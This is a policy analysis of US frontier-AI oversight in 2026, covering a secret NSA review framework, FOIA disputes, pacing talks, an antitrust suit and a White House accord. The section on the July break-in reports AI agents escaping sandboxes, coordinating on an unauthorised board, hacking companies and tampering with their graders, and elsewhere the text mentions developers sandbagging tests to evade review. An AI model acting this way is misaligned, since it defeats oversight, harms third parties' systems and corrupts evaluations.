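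The best evidence on this point is the government's list of withheld records, which Bot Mutiny summarises. Of the 30 records, 28 are messages to AI companies identifying the trusted partners cleared for early access to a covered model. The messages date from 25 June to 17 September, so the practice continued long after the export controls on Anthropic ended. The government says the names came from confidential customer lists it had received for national security purposes.

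"Licensing" is a fair description of early access, at least for companies that take part, but the evidence that it describes general release is much weaker. Thierer's comparison with Biden also needs some care, because Biden's reporting duty was compulsory for the companies it covered but did not let officials choose a developer's customers.

### A civilian agency

Representative Lori Trahan, a Democratic co-sponsor of the FRONTIER Act, a bill on frontier AI oversight, wants a civilian agency in charge. She argues that people could see and question the agency's work, whereas the current scheme is "buried inside the national security apparatus" (quoted in Nolan).

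The NSA, whose director decides which models are covered, is an intelligence agency within the Defense Department. It protects sensitive American systems and also breaks into foreign ones. A model that finds unknown software flaws is useful for both jobs, and the agency may sometimes prefer exploiting a flaw to having it fixed. Semafor's column describes an advantage in offensive hacking as a benefit of early access, which lends some support to Trahan's concern.

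The NSA knows more than most civilian bodies about how foreign governments attack computer systems, and much of that knowledge is classified. A civilian agency without that knowledge might write an easier test. Civilian bodies, including the Treasury and the Office of the National Cyber Director (ONCD), already have a part in the scheme.

Civilian agencies can be secretive too. The Commerce Department took two Anthropic models off the market with an unpublished letter, and the text of the testing agreements made by the department's CAISI is not public. Moving the review to a civilian agency would reduce the conflict of interest and make it easier to question officials in open hearings, but Congress would also have to require that the rules be published.

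### Firms outside the room

Nolan reports that smaller and open-source developers worry the framework will entrench closed models that customers regard as "government-approved". Stan (2026) similarly argues in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that the large companies that have read the rules can plan a launch around the review and reassure customers about it, and that they also had a chance to edit the draft.

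The talks included more companies than this objection suggests. Forlini's sources said that various smaller companies attended the August briefing, and the White House official told Axios that the administration was talking to "many more" companies than Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Few small developers have a model that would count as state of the art. Makers of open models may even benefit, because the framework does not apply to them. Axios also reported that the companies involved were largely relying on memory, so even they may not have a copy of the text.

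Still, developers that officials have not briefed cannot look up whether their next model is likely to be covered. Semafor reported industry concerns that such firms may not volunteer for the review because they know too little about the process. This should bother the administration too, since it set up the review to see powerful models early.

Publishing the framework would solve the problem for small developers of closed models, but it would do less for developers of open models. They are unsure whether they could submit a model at all, and if customers come to expect a federal review, these developers would need a way to take part as well as access to the rules.

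### What a study of regulatory capture found

Regulatory capture happens when rules come to serve the firms they govern rather than the public. In *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?*, Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024) reviewed the social science literature on capture, then interviewed 17 AI policy experts about which outcomes in the United States would count as capture, which companies were seeking influence, and how.

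The experts worried mainly about having no regulation, weak regulation, or regulation that favours some policy goals too heavily over others. They most often named these channels of influence:

| Channel | Interviews (of 17) | How it works |
|---|---|---|
| Agenda-setting | 15 | Steering officials towards some problems and away from others |
| Advocacy | 13 | Lobbying and similar efforts to persuade |
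| Academic capture | 10 | Influencing research and researchers |
| Information management | 9 | Controlling what policymakers know |
| Cultural capture through status | 7 | Benefiting from officials' deference to prestigious firms |
| Media capture | 7 | Shaping news coverage |

Private drafting makes agenda-setting and information management harder to detect. If a company persuaded officials to leave out incident reporting, for instance, outsiders would be unable to tell the omission from an oversight.

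The interviews by Wei and colleagues record what 17 experts believed, so they cannot show how often companies succeed. They also predate the framework. The findings fit the fear that the rules will be weak better than small developers' fear of being shut out, although one scheme could have both faults. Publishing the framework would help only partly, because officials who depend on companies for information can be captured even when the process is public. The study also recommends more technical expertise in government, independent funding for AI research and better access for civil society.

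### The case for confidentiality

A developer that knows the test questions can train a model to do badly on those tasks to escape review. Questions about hacking may also show attackers which techniques the NSA considers important. According to TechRadar's *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework*, the White House has argued that parts of the evaluation must stay secret and that national security tests could contain classified information.

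Developers may also hand over less about their customers and unfixed flaws if they expect to read about it later.

Research on bargaining supports some privacy for the talks themselves. In *Open-Door or Closed-Door?*, David Stasavage (2004) modelled negotiators who act for constituents. In public, they have a reason to take excessively hard positions to show their loyalty, which makes a breakdown more likely. In private, they can compromise, but their constituents find it harder to tell whom they are serving. An official who publicly demanded a 30-day delay might be embarrassed to settle for ten, even if ten were enough. However, secrecy harms the public most when it has reason to doubt its negotiators, such as a fear of capture.

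Andrea Prat (2005), in *The Wrong Kind of Transparency*, studied experts who want to look competent. If outsiders can see an expert's decision but not its outcome, the expert may ignore good evidence and do what a competent person would usually do.

This could affect model reviews. Suppose 30% of submitted models are dangerous. Half the officials are right 95% of the time, the other half are right 60% of the time, and no official knows which half they are in. If a test indicates danger, there is about a 60% chance that the model is dangerous, so the official should delay it.

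But poor judges raise more false alarms. Observers who assume that officials follow their tests would update their opinion of this official as follows:

| What observers see | Chance they give that the official is good, after a delay | After an approval |
|---|---|---|
| Only the decision | 41% | 56% |
| The decision, and later whether the model was dangerous | 41% on average | 31% on average |

Publishing each decision as it happens could make reviews worse, because an official who cares about reputation will approve a model that they ought to delay. Publishing decisions together with what officials later learned about the model could make reviews better, because delaying it would then be better for the official's reputation as well.

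Both papers are theoretical, and neither is about AI. They support keeping bargaining and individual judgements private. The framework is a general procedure that officials finished writing in July, and neither model gives a reason to keep it secret.

### What US openness laws require

The Administrative Procedure Act of 1946 normally requires an agency to publish a proposed rule, invite comments from anyone, and explain the final version. This applies even to routine matters. In March 2026, ONCD published its proposed rules for handling records requests, *Implementing the Freedom of Information Act and Privacy Act* (2026), in the Federal Register.

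The AI framework may be exempt from notice and comment. The Act exempts general statements of policy, rules of agency procedure and military functions. A scheme that binds nobody looks like a policy statement, and the NSA's role lets the government argue that the military exemption applies. Courts look past the label if an agency treats its guidance as binding in practice. But a developer making that argument would have to show what happens to companies that refuse, and none has said publicly that it refused.

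The Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) requires agencies to publish general policies in the Federal Register, even when they need not seek comments. Agencies generally cannot use an unpublished policy against someone who had no actual notice of it. This would help a developer that had not been briefed if officials tried to use the framework against that developer. The government could reply that an arrangement with a few willing companies isn't a general policy, or that a FOIA exemption covers the text.

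The Federal Advisory Committee Act of 1972 requires groups that include outsiders and advise the government to have a charter and a balanced membership, and usually to announce their meetings and open them to the public. The courts have read the Act narrowly, though it would seem to cover companies that comment on a draft. In 2005 the federal appeals court in Washington ruled on Vice President Cheney's energy task force, which had consulted industry behind closed doors. It held that outsiders who take part in the meetings of a committee of officials count as members only if they have a vote or a veto. The AI companies sent back edits, according to Axios, but no account describes them as having a veto. Companies that each give their own advice also generally fall outside the Act.

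The remaining option is a request for records under FOIA, which anyone can make. The agency must release a requested record unless one of nine exemptions applies, and even then it must release any part that it can reasonably separate from the exempt material. Since 2016, to withhold material, an agency has generally also had to identify a foreseeable harm from disclosure. ONCD's *2025 Chief FOIA Officer Report* (2026) says that the office confirms in its response letters that it has considered this harm.

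Protect Democracy's *Memorandum of Points and Authorities in Support of Plaintiff's Motion* (2026) asked the court to speed up processing of the request. Courts consider whether the matter is urgent for the public, whether delay would damage a significant interest, and whether the request concerns federal activity. The group noted that in 2006 a court had ordered quick processing of records on the legal basis for warrantless wiretapping, in time for congressional hearings. But a successful motion only brings a faster decision, and the request can still be denied.

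In October it was no, for all 60 pages. The government's grounds for withholding the framework vary in strength:

- **Classification.** The government says disclosure could gravely damage national security. Even if the framework was unclassified in August, the standing order on classified information lets agencies classify a document after someone requests it, under stricter procedures. A judge would usually defer to a detailed explanation.
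- **The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015.** This law protects threat information that companies share with the government. It is hard to see how it covers a procedure that officials wrote themselves.
- **Privilege.** Agencies can protect drafts and legal advice. The Supreme Court held in 1975 that they cannot use the privilege for internal deliberations to hide the working law they actually apply. The privilege for presidential communications can reach final documents, but in 2013 a judge ordered the release of an unclassified presidential directive on foreign aid that the White House had distributed widely as policy.

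The government also identified only one record on the framework's legal authority, the draft executive order from May. That does not answer Protect Democracy's complaint that nobody has named a statutory basis for the framework, though it does not prove that none exists. Bot Mutiny found no court ruling on the exemptions as of 6 November.

### The Federal Reserve's secret models

The US Federal Reserve has faced a similar problem with its bank stress tests. Each year it imagines a severe recession and uses its own models to estimate how much each large bank would lose. Since 2020 the result has helped set the extra capital buffer each bank must hold. The buffer is roughly the fall in the bank's capital ratio during the imagined recession plus a year of planned dividends, with a minimum of 2.5% of risk-weighted assets. For a bank with $1 trillion of risk-weighted assets, a fall of 3.5 percentage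 points and dividends of 0.5 points would mean a 4% buffer, or $40 billion.

For years the Fed kept its full stress-test models confidential, for reasons that resemble the case for a classified AI test. Banks that had seen the models could adjust their portfolios to look safer without becoming safer. They might also all buy the assets on which the models projected small losses, so that one error in the models would hit many banks at once.

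Yet the Fed published a lot about its stress tests. It released the recession scenario, but tested banks on the portfolios they had held at the end of the previous year, which they could no longer change. It also published each bank's results and descriptions of its own models. From 2019 it added estimated losses on hypothetical loans, as examples of what the models produced.

Banks still objected that the Fed was using secret models to set binding requirements. On 24 December 2024 the Bank Policy Institute, the American Bankers Association, the US Chamber of Commerce and two Ohio groups sued, arguing that the Fed should have put its models and scenarios through notice and comment. The day before, the Fed had announced that it would seek major changes to the tests, citing the changing legal landscape. In October 2025 it proposed to publish the models and invite comments on them and on future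 scenarios. Michael Barr, a Fed governor who opposed the proposal, warned that it would weaken the tests and make them easier to game.

The Fed's stress tests show that a regulator can disclose its procedure, sample questions and results for years while keeping the core of a test private. The AI framework's critics are mostly asking for less than the Fed disclosed before the lawsuit. But gaming is a bigger danger with AI, because a bank usually has to spend money changing what it owns to get a better result, while a developer might only need some extra training. A leak could also do more harm, since AI test material might help someone break into a power station and the Fed's loss models would not.

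The banks could also challenge the stress test because it rests on a statute and produces a number that binds them, whereas the AI review is officially voluntary and produces no public decision.

Companies that take a test often can also work out a secret cutoff sooner. Suppose an AI test runs from 0 to 100 and the cutoff is secret. A developer that can measure its own models' scores could ask officials whether each model is covered, as the executive order allows. At best, each answer halves the range in which the cutoff might lie, so four answers narrow it from 100 points to about six. Large companies with many models would therefore learn roughly where the cutoff is before a newcomer could.

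### Publishing the procedure without the test

Officials could publish most of the procedure while keeping the test items secret. An examining board does much the same when it publishes a syllabus and marking scheme but not next year's questions. Protect Democracy is not asking for the classified benchmarks or thresholds, and the coalition has accepted some redaction, so the two sides are closer than a refusal to release a single page suggests. The reasons for secrecy apply to different parts of the scheme:

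| Part | Best reason to withhold it | What officials could publish |
|---|---|---|
| Steps, deadlines and reviewing agencies | Weak once the procedure is in use | The full text, with specific redactions |
| Legal basis | Privilege protects lawyers' advice | The law or order that officials rely on |
| Test items | Gaming, and help for attackers | The broad skills tested, and old items that are safe to release |
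| Cutoff score | Developers could aim just below it | A public screen for models that may need review |
| Trusted partners | Customer secrets, and targets for attackers | Selection criteria and the number of partners |
| Results for a model | Unfixed flaws | After launch, that a review took place and how long it lasted |
| Talks with developers | Candour | Who met, and later the changes each company requested |

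The cutoff is the hardest part. If officials publish it, a developer can train a model to score just below it, but if they keep it secret, developers that have never been through a review cannot plan. The public screen that De Mooy suggests would help most of those developers without revealing the cutoff.

Publishing the procedure would also settle whether the framework affects training pace. Its only possible effect depends on whose employees lose access to a model during the review, and officials could disclose that without revealing any test questions.

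## Talks on slowing training and the antitrust dispute, July to November 2026

The federal review framework covers nearly finished models. In the summer of 2026, developers began to argue publicly about how fast to train the next ones, and Anthropic's chief executive asked the government to let rivals discuss the pace of training with one another. Some companies paused training on their own, three of them held private talks with no published agenda, and subscribers sued. No public evidence shows that the developers agreed on a slower pace, either among themselves or with the government.

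### The July break-in and the employees' letter

In July, OpenAI put about 1,200 AI agents, programs that use a language model to carry out tasks on their own, through a set of hacking exercises called ExploitGym. Most of them ran an unreleased research model and the rest ran GPT-5.6 Sol, according to Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements*. The agents were supposed to stay inside sandboxes (sealed test environments), but they exchanged more than 70,000 messages on an unauthorised message board, reached the internet and attacked other companies' systems. About 700 took part, according to Il Foglio's *The vices and virtues of the AI giants* (2026), an opinion column that draws on an investigation by METR, a non-profit that tests AI models. The agents also tried to tamper with the software that graded them.

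OpenAI disclosed on 21 July that its models had hacked at least two companies, Hugging Face and Modal Labs, to try to score higher on a test, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Anthropic then disclosed that its own models had breached three organisations during misconfigured tests, Anadolu Agency reported that month.

On 28 July, more than 1,200 employees of frontier developers, including some senior executives, published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, describes it as a request for help building the tools to slow AI development if that ever becomes necessary. The signatories wanted the US government to support an international effort to develop technical and governance tools to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI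 development" (MLex, *Frontier US AI employees call for 'pacing' of development*, 2026). "Automated" refers to AI systems that do AI research.

The employees acknowledged "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" but did not ask anyone to slow down yet. Lawyers later quoted the phrase against the employers.

### Pauses that each company chose alone

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that the July break-in had forced the company to pause training. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the company stopped deployment-focused reinforcement learning, a part of post-training, for two weeks and held back its largest planned run of that kind until 28 August. Anthropic wrote on 31 August, in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), that it had halted external cyber evaluations and suspended its riskier reinforcement-learning environments for several weeks.

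In late September OpenAI announced a wider pause, covering other training, evaluation and tool use by its most capable models. Press Trust of India attributed the pause to an agent that got around internet restrictions during a training run on 20 September. The Associated Press linked it to summer incidents in which agents had probed US government websites.

Unlike almost everything else the government had obtained from developers, these decisions affected training itself, but their effect was small. If training compute keeps growing about fourfold a year, and a pause delays the next large run by exactly as long as it lasts, a two-week pause would put a developer about 5% below the trend. Anthropic later postponed its next pre-training run by at least six weeks, according to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026). Under the same assumptions,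 a six-week delay would put it about 15% below the trend.

The accounts describe the pauses as responses to safety and security problems, and none mentions a promise to a rival or an official. The lack of any reported promise matters legally because antitrust law leaves each company free to slow its own work. A company that pauses on its own can also resume without anyone else's agreement.

### Amodei's three steps

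On 12 September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for a general slowdown. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he wrote that he wanted companies to take enough time to make their models safe, and outsiders to confirm that they had. He added that pacing did not mean halting training.

He wrote that one reason was AI's much faster progress since roughly that summer, which he attributed mainly to models helping to build their successors. The other was his fear that within 6 to 12 months a swarm like OpenAI's, but more capable and no better behaved, could take over the entire internet with a lasting botnet, a network of hijacked computers. He thought an extra year or two would now be useful because researchers could study current models for the faults they expected in stronger ones. A pause would have made little sense in 2023, in his view, because models were then too weak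 for researchers to learn much about the dangers from them.

The first of his three steps was to embed outside evaluators in each company, with access much like an employee's. They would check safety practices, report incidents and examine both the finished models and how the company trains them. Anthropic committed to this without waiting for anyone else. Il Foglio considers that promise credible because it is expensive and exposes the company to bad publicity. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* is more critical, noting that Anthropic has since hired Accenture as an evaluator for $1 billion over five years. Amodei compared the evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators station inside banks, but those supervisors do not depend on the bank for a contract.

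In the second step, developers in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress. Based on the essay, the law firm Holland & Knight says those limits might cover the amount of training compute, the structure of training runs, and the use of AI to improve AI. If a model showed a dangerous skill, the company might also have to pass certain safety tests before developing it further. The proposal came closer to a compute cap than any known arrangement with the government, but it included no figures.

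Amodei thought some of this coordination would need the government's help. Officials could mediate between the companies "or at least enable" their discussions, he wrote, according to *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026), an Associated Press report carried by AsiaOne. They would not have to take part, but would have to issue "a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". The result could have been an unusual arrangement in which the government authorised closed-door talks but did not attend them. He also wrote that regulation would be the most effective way to set the pace, since it would bind companies that did not want to cooperate.

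The third step was to try to reach agreement with authoritarian governments. According to The Times of Israel's *The problem with slowing down AI*, Amodei ranked the possible deals by difficulty. A ban on obviously dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons, would be the easiest. Testing before release would be harder, and a "speed limit" on models that improve themselves would be harder still. The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?* points out a tension in the plan, which asks the United States to slow down while widening its lead over China through chip controls. China Daily complained that a global framework without China "is not quite global".

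Il Foglio asks whether stopping an agent from escaping a badly configured sandbox requires a worldwide agreement on pace. It suggests certified test environments, minimal permissions for agents, fast incident reports and full liability for negligence. These measures would probably have prevented much of the damage in July, and they are easier to enforce than such an agreement. They do less to address Amodei's other worry, that models may improve faster than anyone learns to contain them. But his figure of 6 to 12 months was a personal judgement for which he gave no calculation.

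### The replies and the private talks

Elon Musk of SpaceXAI shared the essay about an hour after it appeared, with the comment "Dario is right", according to The Legal 500's *Demandados por querer ir más despacio* (2026). Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind also agreed. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google And SpaceXAI Sued Over Alleged Deal* (2026) reproduces the reply from Altman, who wrote that "we need to pace the frontier" and promised that OpenAI, too, would accept independent evaluators. None of the published replies contains a date, a training limit or a speed.

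Altman also said OpenAI did not need to wait for legislation or an antitrust exemption before starting work on safety. On 15 September Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global policy, told a briefing in Washington that the company had already been talking to Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks. His statement is the main evidence for these talks. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI, Anthropic And Google DeepMind Discuss AI Safety*, relaying Bloomberg, says the talks appeared to be about safety cooperation, not about slowing or halting development.

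The same day, Anthropic's Tom Brown spoke by video with Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick and Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer. They discussed AI safety risks, according to unnamed people familiar with the meeting cited in a Bloomberg report carried by The Straits Times. Anthropic declined to comment. The Defense Department said only that it keeps in contact with frontier developers and that its position on Anthropic, which it had blacklisted, had not changed.

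President Trump had already rejected new rules, writing on 14 September that his presidency was the only guardrail AI needed and that slowing down would help China. In another comment, quoted in Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Google face antitrust lawsuit*, he called the idea of AI destroying humanity "a HOAX". Lutnick and Michael therefore had little room to offer Brown a slowdown, even if he asked for one.

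Nobody has published an agenda, minutes or a list of participants for either set of talks. It is unclear whether the three developers told one another when their next training runs would start or how large they would be. It is also unclear whether Brown raised an antitrust waiver with Lutnick and Michael. Lehane's account of the developers' talks may be complete, but a company that had discussed a joint slowdown would have had good legal reasons to call the subject "safety".

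### Sharing threats and agreeing to produce less

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US antitrust law, forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts treat some agreements between rivals, such as those to fix prices or simply restrict output, as illegal "per se", so companies cannot defend them by citing their benefits. Courts judge most other agreements under the "rule of reason", weighing the harm to competition against any benefit to it.

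Sharing information about threats is usually safe under antitrust law. A developer that warns its rivals about a new way to make models misbehave helps them repair their products, and the companies still compete to build the best model. In 2014 the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) said that properly designed exchanges of technical cyber threat information were unlikely to raise antitrust concerns. An analysis on Mondaq stresses that the statement covered information such as threat signatures and defences, not prices, output or strategic plans. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had reportedly begun such an exchange by April 2026, when Semafor's *DOJ antitrust chief wants US to be AI giant* (2026) mentioned their partnership against Chinese copying of their models.

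An agreement on pace changes what each company expects of its rivals, and that is exactly its appeal. Imagine two developers that each rank the possible outcomes from 1 (worst) to 4 (best):

| | B keeps racing | B slows down |
|---|---|---|
| A keeps racing | A gets 2, B gets 2 | A gets 4, B gets 1 |
| A slows down | A gets 1, B gets 4 | A gets 3, B gets 3 |

A does better by racing whatever B does, and the same is true for B. Both therefore race and get 2, though they could each get 3 by slowing down together. A binding agreement solves this problem, but the same table would describe an ordinary cartel if "slows down" were changed to "charges high prices". The companies' payoffs aren't enough to distinguish the two cases, because they leave out the effects on customers who want better models and on strangers whose systems an escaped agent might attack.

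A court applying the rule of reason probably wouldn't give those strangers much weight. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), an engineers' society had banned competitive bidding on the ground that low bids would lead to unsafe buildings. The Supreme Court rejected that defence. Competitors may argue that an agreement helps competition, but not that competition itself is bad for the public, which is a question for Congress. According to The Legal 500, the law firm Vinson & Elkins therefore considers the rule of reason a fragile basis for a joint slowdown, though a good one for joint safety testing.

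Antitrust law also covers agreements about the speed of innovation. In 1969 the Justice Department settled a case against American carmakers, which it had accused of conspiring to delay pollution-control equipment. The AI developers would say that their delay makes the product safer, whereas the carmakers' alleged delay made it worse for the public, but the *Professional Engineers* ruling makes it hard for them to rely on that distinction.

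The antitrust risk depends largely on how the companies write the agreement. Holland & Knight contrasts a promise to slow down collectively with a promise to fund safety research together while each company sets its own timetable. A shared test falls somewhere between the two. It resembles an industry safety standard if each developer decides how to respond to the results, but it limits output if the developers agree that nobody will start a new training run until everyone has passed.

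### The class action of 18 September

Six days after the essay, four subscribers to ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in the federal court for the Northern District of California. They want to represent all paying subscribers in the United States. The plaintiffs come from Florida and California, according to Law360's *AI Cos. Hit With Antitrust Suit Over Deal To 'Pace The Frontier'*.

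The plaintiffs argue that the companies made the agreement in public. In their view, Amodei's essay was the offer, and the other executives accepted it the same day by posting their support. They say the July statement, which senior employees of several companies signed, shows the plan taking shape earlier. The plaintiffs object to rivals deciding together "that competition is too dangerous", a phrase from the complaint quoted in CBS News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal deal*. They do not object to a company slowing down by itself, or to companies asking Congress for regulation or an exemption.

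An agreement can be illegal even if the parties make it openly. In 2006 the FTC took action against Valassis, a publisher of newspaper advertising inserts, after its chief executive used a call with investors to describe the terms on which the company would end a price war with its only rival. But the FTC enforces a broader law than the Sherman Act and can pursue an invitation to collude that nobody accepted, while the subscribers have to show an actual agreement.

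That may be difficult, because under *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007) a complaint needs facts that suggest a real agreement, and similar behaviour by rivals is not enough. Musk did not commit to anything specific by saying "Dario is right". Altman made a specific promise, but it was about evaluators, not pace. The July statement was addressed to the government, and the Constitution generally protects companies that jointly lobby for a law, even one that would hurt their competitors. The private talks Lehane described could give the plaintiffs stronger evidence, if the case survives long enough for them to demand the companies' internal documents.

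The plaintiffs would also have to prove a loss. If a joint slowdown made a $20 monthly subscription worth $1 less, every million subscribers would together lose $12 million a year, which antitrust law would triple to $36 million. But to prove the $1 loss, the plaintiffs would need to show how good the models would have been without the agreement.

The defendants did not respond publicly in the days after the filing. On 19 November, The Legal 500 described the case as still before the San Francisco court and reported no ruling.

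### What antitrust officials offered

"Regulation plus antitrust exemption sure sounds like moat-digging," Andrew Ferguson, the FTC's chairman, said on 15 September, meaning that the two together would keep new competitors out. Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield* reports that he questioned the sincerity of companies that wanted both. Smaller technology firms had similar doubts, according to PYMNTS's *Lawmakers Question AI Industry Push for Antitrust Waiver*.

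Lina Khan, who chaired the FTC under President Biden, agreed with Ferguson that AI companies should get no special treatment. She argued that existing law could already deal with dangerous or defective products. Jonathan Kanter, who ran the Justice Department's antitrust division in the same years, said companies do not need to coordinate to make safe products, and that genuine collaboration on safety and security needs no exemption because the law already allows it.

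Stanley Woodward, the current head of the antitrust division, was the most accommodating. On 17 September he said the department was considering updating its 2014 guidance on cyber threats to take account of AI, according to Perfil's *EE.UU. evalúa actualizar reglas antimonopolio ante los nuevos riesgos de la IA*. He also said he would meet any frontier developer that asked, but none had. Three weeks later Koenig (2026), in *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*, reported that AI companies had approached Congress and federal regulators about a broad exemption that would allow a coordinated slowdown. Either the companies had changed their minds after Woodward spoke or they had gone to other officials. The exemption they discussed was also much broader than the "narrow waiver" in Amodei's essay.

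All four seem to accept, or at least leave room for, ordinary safety cooperation, but none endorsed a joint slowdown, which is what worries the companies' lawyers. As Asianet Newsable describes it, a bill from Senators Jim Banks and Adam Schiff would protect the sharing of information about loss of control, cyber and biological threats, and Chinese attempts to extract data. It does not mention pace, so it would not cover a joint slowdown either.

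The Justice Department and the FTC withdrew their general guidelines on collaboration between competitors in December 2024 and asked for comments on a replacement in February 2026. They were still working on it in July, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *The Prompt* (2026). The agencies appear to have issued no guidance on AI safety cooperation by 17 November, when the Chamber's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) asked its contributors whether companies needed any.

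A developer could meanwhile ask for a business review letter, in which the Justice Department says whether it would currently challenge a proposed arrangement. The department normally publishes both the request and its answer, so the public would also learn what the companies wanted to do. But neither a letter nor guidance binds private plaintiffs, such as those who filed the September lawsuit. Miller argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that several existing routes still leave more room for joint safety work than the debate over a waiver suggests.

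### Section 708 of the Defense Production Act

The Defense Production Act, which President Biden used to require compute reports, offers stronger protection. Section 708 lets the government sponsor a "voluntary agreement" between competitors and gives them a defence against antitrust claims. Most of the Act expires unless Congress extends it, but section 708 has no expiry date and remains in force. The Federal Emergency Management Agency used it during the Covid-19 pandemic to let companies coordinate supplies of medical equipment, and the Energy Department used it in 2025 for nuclear fuel.

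For AI developers the procedure would work roughly like this:

1. The president, or a Senate-confirmed official acting for him, finds that conditions may pose a direct threat to national defence. The Act's definition of national defence includes protecting critical infrastructure, so a threat of large cyber attacks could qualify.
2. The official gets the attorney general's approval to consult the companies. The attorney general must first consult the chairman of the FTC.
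3. An official chairs the meetings at which the companies develop the agreement, with the Justice Department and the FTC present. The government announces each meeting in the Federal Register at least seven days ahead and keeps a verbatim transcript.
4. The sponsoring official certifies that the agreement is necessary. The attorney general must find in writing that no less anticompetitive method would reasonably do the job, and publish that finding.
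5. The companies keep their records for five years and let officials inspect them. The agreement itself lapses after five years unless the government renews it.

A company that follows these rules has a defence in civil and criminal cases under state and federal antitrust law. It must prove that its actions fell within the approved agreement, and the government must have actively supervised them. The defence fails if the other side shows that the company acted in order to break antitrust law.

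The public can attend the meetings unless the subject falls under the exceptions in federal open-meetings law, which include classified matters and trade secrets. Talks about training runs would involve a lot of both, so the meetings might well be closed. Outsiders would still know that a meeting was taking place, who was sponsoring it and what the attorney general had concluded, and a court or congressional committee could seek the transcript. The waiver Amodei described would not have required an official to attend.

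It is less certain that section 708 could cover a slowdown. Past agreements have mostly helped companies produce or deliver more of something the country needed. But the section does not require agreements to raise output, and one that limited output could arguably serve national defence by preventing attacks on power stations. A challenger would reply that Congress never meant a defence production law to authorise agreements to produce less. The attorney general would also have to explain why better-secured test environments or a published regulation would not be enough.

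The government has to start the process, and Trump regards slowing down as a gift to China. The defence also covers only what companies do while developing or carrying out an agreement under section 708. It could not cover anything the four defendants in San Francisco wrote on 12 September.

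## The White House accord, September to December 2026

Seventeen days after calling for a slowdown, Dario Amodei signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence (the Accord) with President Trump and five other executives. The Accord is voluntary and does not mention a slowdown. Its text is public, unlike that of the federal review framework, but the companies and officials settled it in private within about a week. "Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI, which he told federal agencies to adopt on the day of the signing.

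### The text

The document, subtitled "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", fills one page and runs to about 300 words. ANI's *Trump-Tech czars sign morally binding accord on super intelligence* reproduces its main clauses. Each company promises four layers of controls and audits:

1. **Internal controls** monitor the capabilities and alignment of its models during training and deployment, in areas such as cyber, biological and chemical threats. They must also ensure that models "do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways", which is presumably a response to the summer's break-ins.
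2. **An internal team** checks that the controls work and that somebody fixes any problems.
3. **An independent external auditor or evaluator** assesses whether the controls work.
4. **An independent committee of the board of directors** receives reports from the staff who run the controls and from the auditors, and makes sure that the company fixes what they find.

The companies also agree to meet regularly to develop standards and best practices. They accept that it may make sense to turn these steps into law "over time".

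The Accord's controls apply during training, an earlier stage than the known parts of the review framework cover. A developer that monitors a model closely during training might decide to stop the run, but the Accord does not require it to stop, whatever it finds. The text contains no compute threshold, compute cap or limit on training pace. It also does not define "frontier models", so each company can decide which of its models count, and it does not specify whether "deployment" includes internal deployment.

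The text also does not require a company to publish its audit results or send them to the government. The signatories claim that the four layers will give the public confidence in the technology, but without published results, that confidence would depend on what the companies say about their own audits.

The external auditor resembles the embedded evaluators that Amodei had proposed, but the Accord does not specify what access the auditor will have. It also includes none of the agreed limits on progress that he wanted.

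### The industry regulator that Trump dropped

The administration had considered a stronger scheme since July. According to unnamed people cited in Eastland and Cook's Bloomberg report, *US considers creating Finra-like watchdog to vet advanced AI models*, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent helped develop a plan for an independent body that would vet AI models and report to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). The body would be based on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private organisation that writes rules for American stockbrokers, inspects them, and can fine or expel them. The SEC supervises FINRA and approves its rules.

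The plan was meant to replace the government's ad hoc interventions with a standing body, which would give developers more certainty about what officials expected. The Commerce Department had just forced Anthropic to switch off two models, and OpenAI had changed a launch at the White House's request. Financial firms, which were worried about hacking, would help the AI industry set the standards.

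Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind published a similar proposal that week, and Sam Altman, Elon Musk and Microsoft's Satya Nadella praised it. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google supported the government's plan over the summer, according to United Daily News's *背後暗交鋒？* (2026), a Chinese-language article that relays reporting from The Wall Street Journal.

Meta's Mark Zuckerberg and Nvidia's Jensen Huang opposed the plan, as did Musk, despite his praise for Hassabis's version. They told Trump they feared it would concentrate too much power in the leading AI companies. Zuckerberg made his case in a mid-August call that Trump suggested, according to Al Bayan's *كواليس مكالمة زوكربيرغ وترامب حول تنظيم الذكاء الاصطناعي* (2026), an Arabic summary of a Politico report. He also wanted any regulator's appointees to share Trump's flexible approach.

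David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, proposed a looser alternative, a voluntary association modelled on the film studios' Motion Picture Association. It appealed because it would avoid strict federal controls, which might delay releases and help China catch up. In *Washington's two AI regulator options are both industry-run*, Constantin (2026) pointed out that companies would have run either body.

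A draft executive order for a self-regulatory organisation circulated inside the administration and then stalled, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Executive Order for New AI Regulator Stalls*, which cites two people who had seen the draft. United Daily News reports that the plan ended because the three executives objected to it.

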